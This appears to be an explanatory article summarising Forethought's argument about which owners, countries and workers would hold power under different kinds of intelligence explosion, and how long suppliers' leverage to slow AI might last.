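Forethought argues that the distribution of power depends on which feedback loops drive an intelligence explosion. The table gives Forethought's account of who would be in control in each kind of explosion, and adds the workers that each kind would still need.

| Loops that drive the explosion | Who would control it | Where | Workers it would still need |
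|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | Most likely the United States | Those who keep power stations and data centres running |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip firms | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also those who make chips and equipment by hand |
| All three | Owners of chips, algorithms and much of heavy industry | Also China, the Gulf states and many others | None in chip production, once AI and robots do all the work |

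In a software-only explosion, the company with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve faster than its rivals and may pull far ahead. ASML and TSMC can't slow it by refusing to supply more, because it doesn't have to wait for them. If progress also requires better chips, those firms and their governments can bargain over the next generation of chips. If it depends on expanding factories, whoever can quickly expand mining, construction and energy supply gains influence.

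Spreading power across more countries would not necessarily give more of it to ordinary people. Forethought is describing the power of owners and governments, not workers. It expects factory growth to favour countries with strong industry and permissive regulation, and thinks authoritarian states might have an advantage for that reason. Workers and residents often find it hardest to refuse in such places. If voters in Ohio reject a data centre and it goes to the Gulf instead, power spreads across more countries, but residents have less say.

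The argument also depends on owners keeping control of what they own. A government could seize a company's data centres or order it to share its algorithms. The company with the best AI might also persuade or pay its suppliers to cooperate.

### How long would the leverage last?

Control over new chips becomes less useful for slowing AI as existing ones accumulate. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a complete halt to chip production two years from now would leave AI companies with about 11 times as much compute for the software loop as a halt today. How much that matters depends on how far AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips, which is still unknown.

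Three scenarios that Forethought considers plausible would give suppliers very different amounts of time. In the gradual one, software and chip research aren't enough to accelerate progress on their own, so it starts at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 while industry expands. Builders, chip firms and governments could have years to bargain. In the rapid scenario, software multiplies effective compute at least a millionfold within months and greatly shortens chip-making delays, so a permit decision that takes effect in three years would come too late to affect progress.

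In the middle scenario, a software explosion slows after about a thousandfold gain, and a slow industrial expansion follows. Suppliers might have little leverage during the first phase and regain it in the second, when AI would need more hardware to improve further. But they would be bargaining with companies whose AI was far more capable than before and might already be designing robots to replace them.

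Automation would also change who has leverage before it removed the need for people. If AI came to depend on a few thousand specialists, each could do more damage by refusing to work, and they would find it easier to organise than millions of workers. But they would also be much cheaper to satisfy. Giving 5,000 people $370,000 each, the amount Samsung's workers negotiated, would cost less than $2 billion, or about 4% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

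Those who use their leverage can also lose it sooner, as Chinese investment in chipmaking suggests. A fab owner who has just faced an 18-day strike has a stronger reason to buy robots, and a developer who can't build in Ohio has a stronger reason to find sites abroad. The day after the election, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, said that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing". People who want to slow AI have the most leverage while its development still depends on them, but many may see no reason to use that leverage until AI is more powerful and depends on them less.

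Governments could keep legal authority over AI even after it no longer needs human workers. A government could still order a fully automated data centre to shut down, or cut off its electricity, if it could enforce the order and was willing to accept the economic damage. Memory chips make up about 35% of South Korea's exports, and when Samsung's workers threatened to strike for 18 days, a government led by a former rights lawyer said it would consider every option to prevent the strike.
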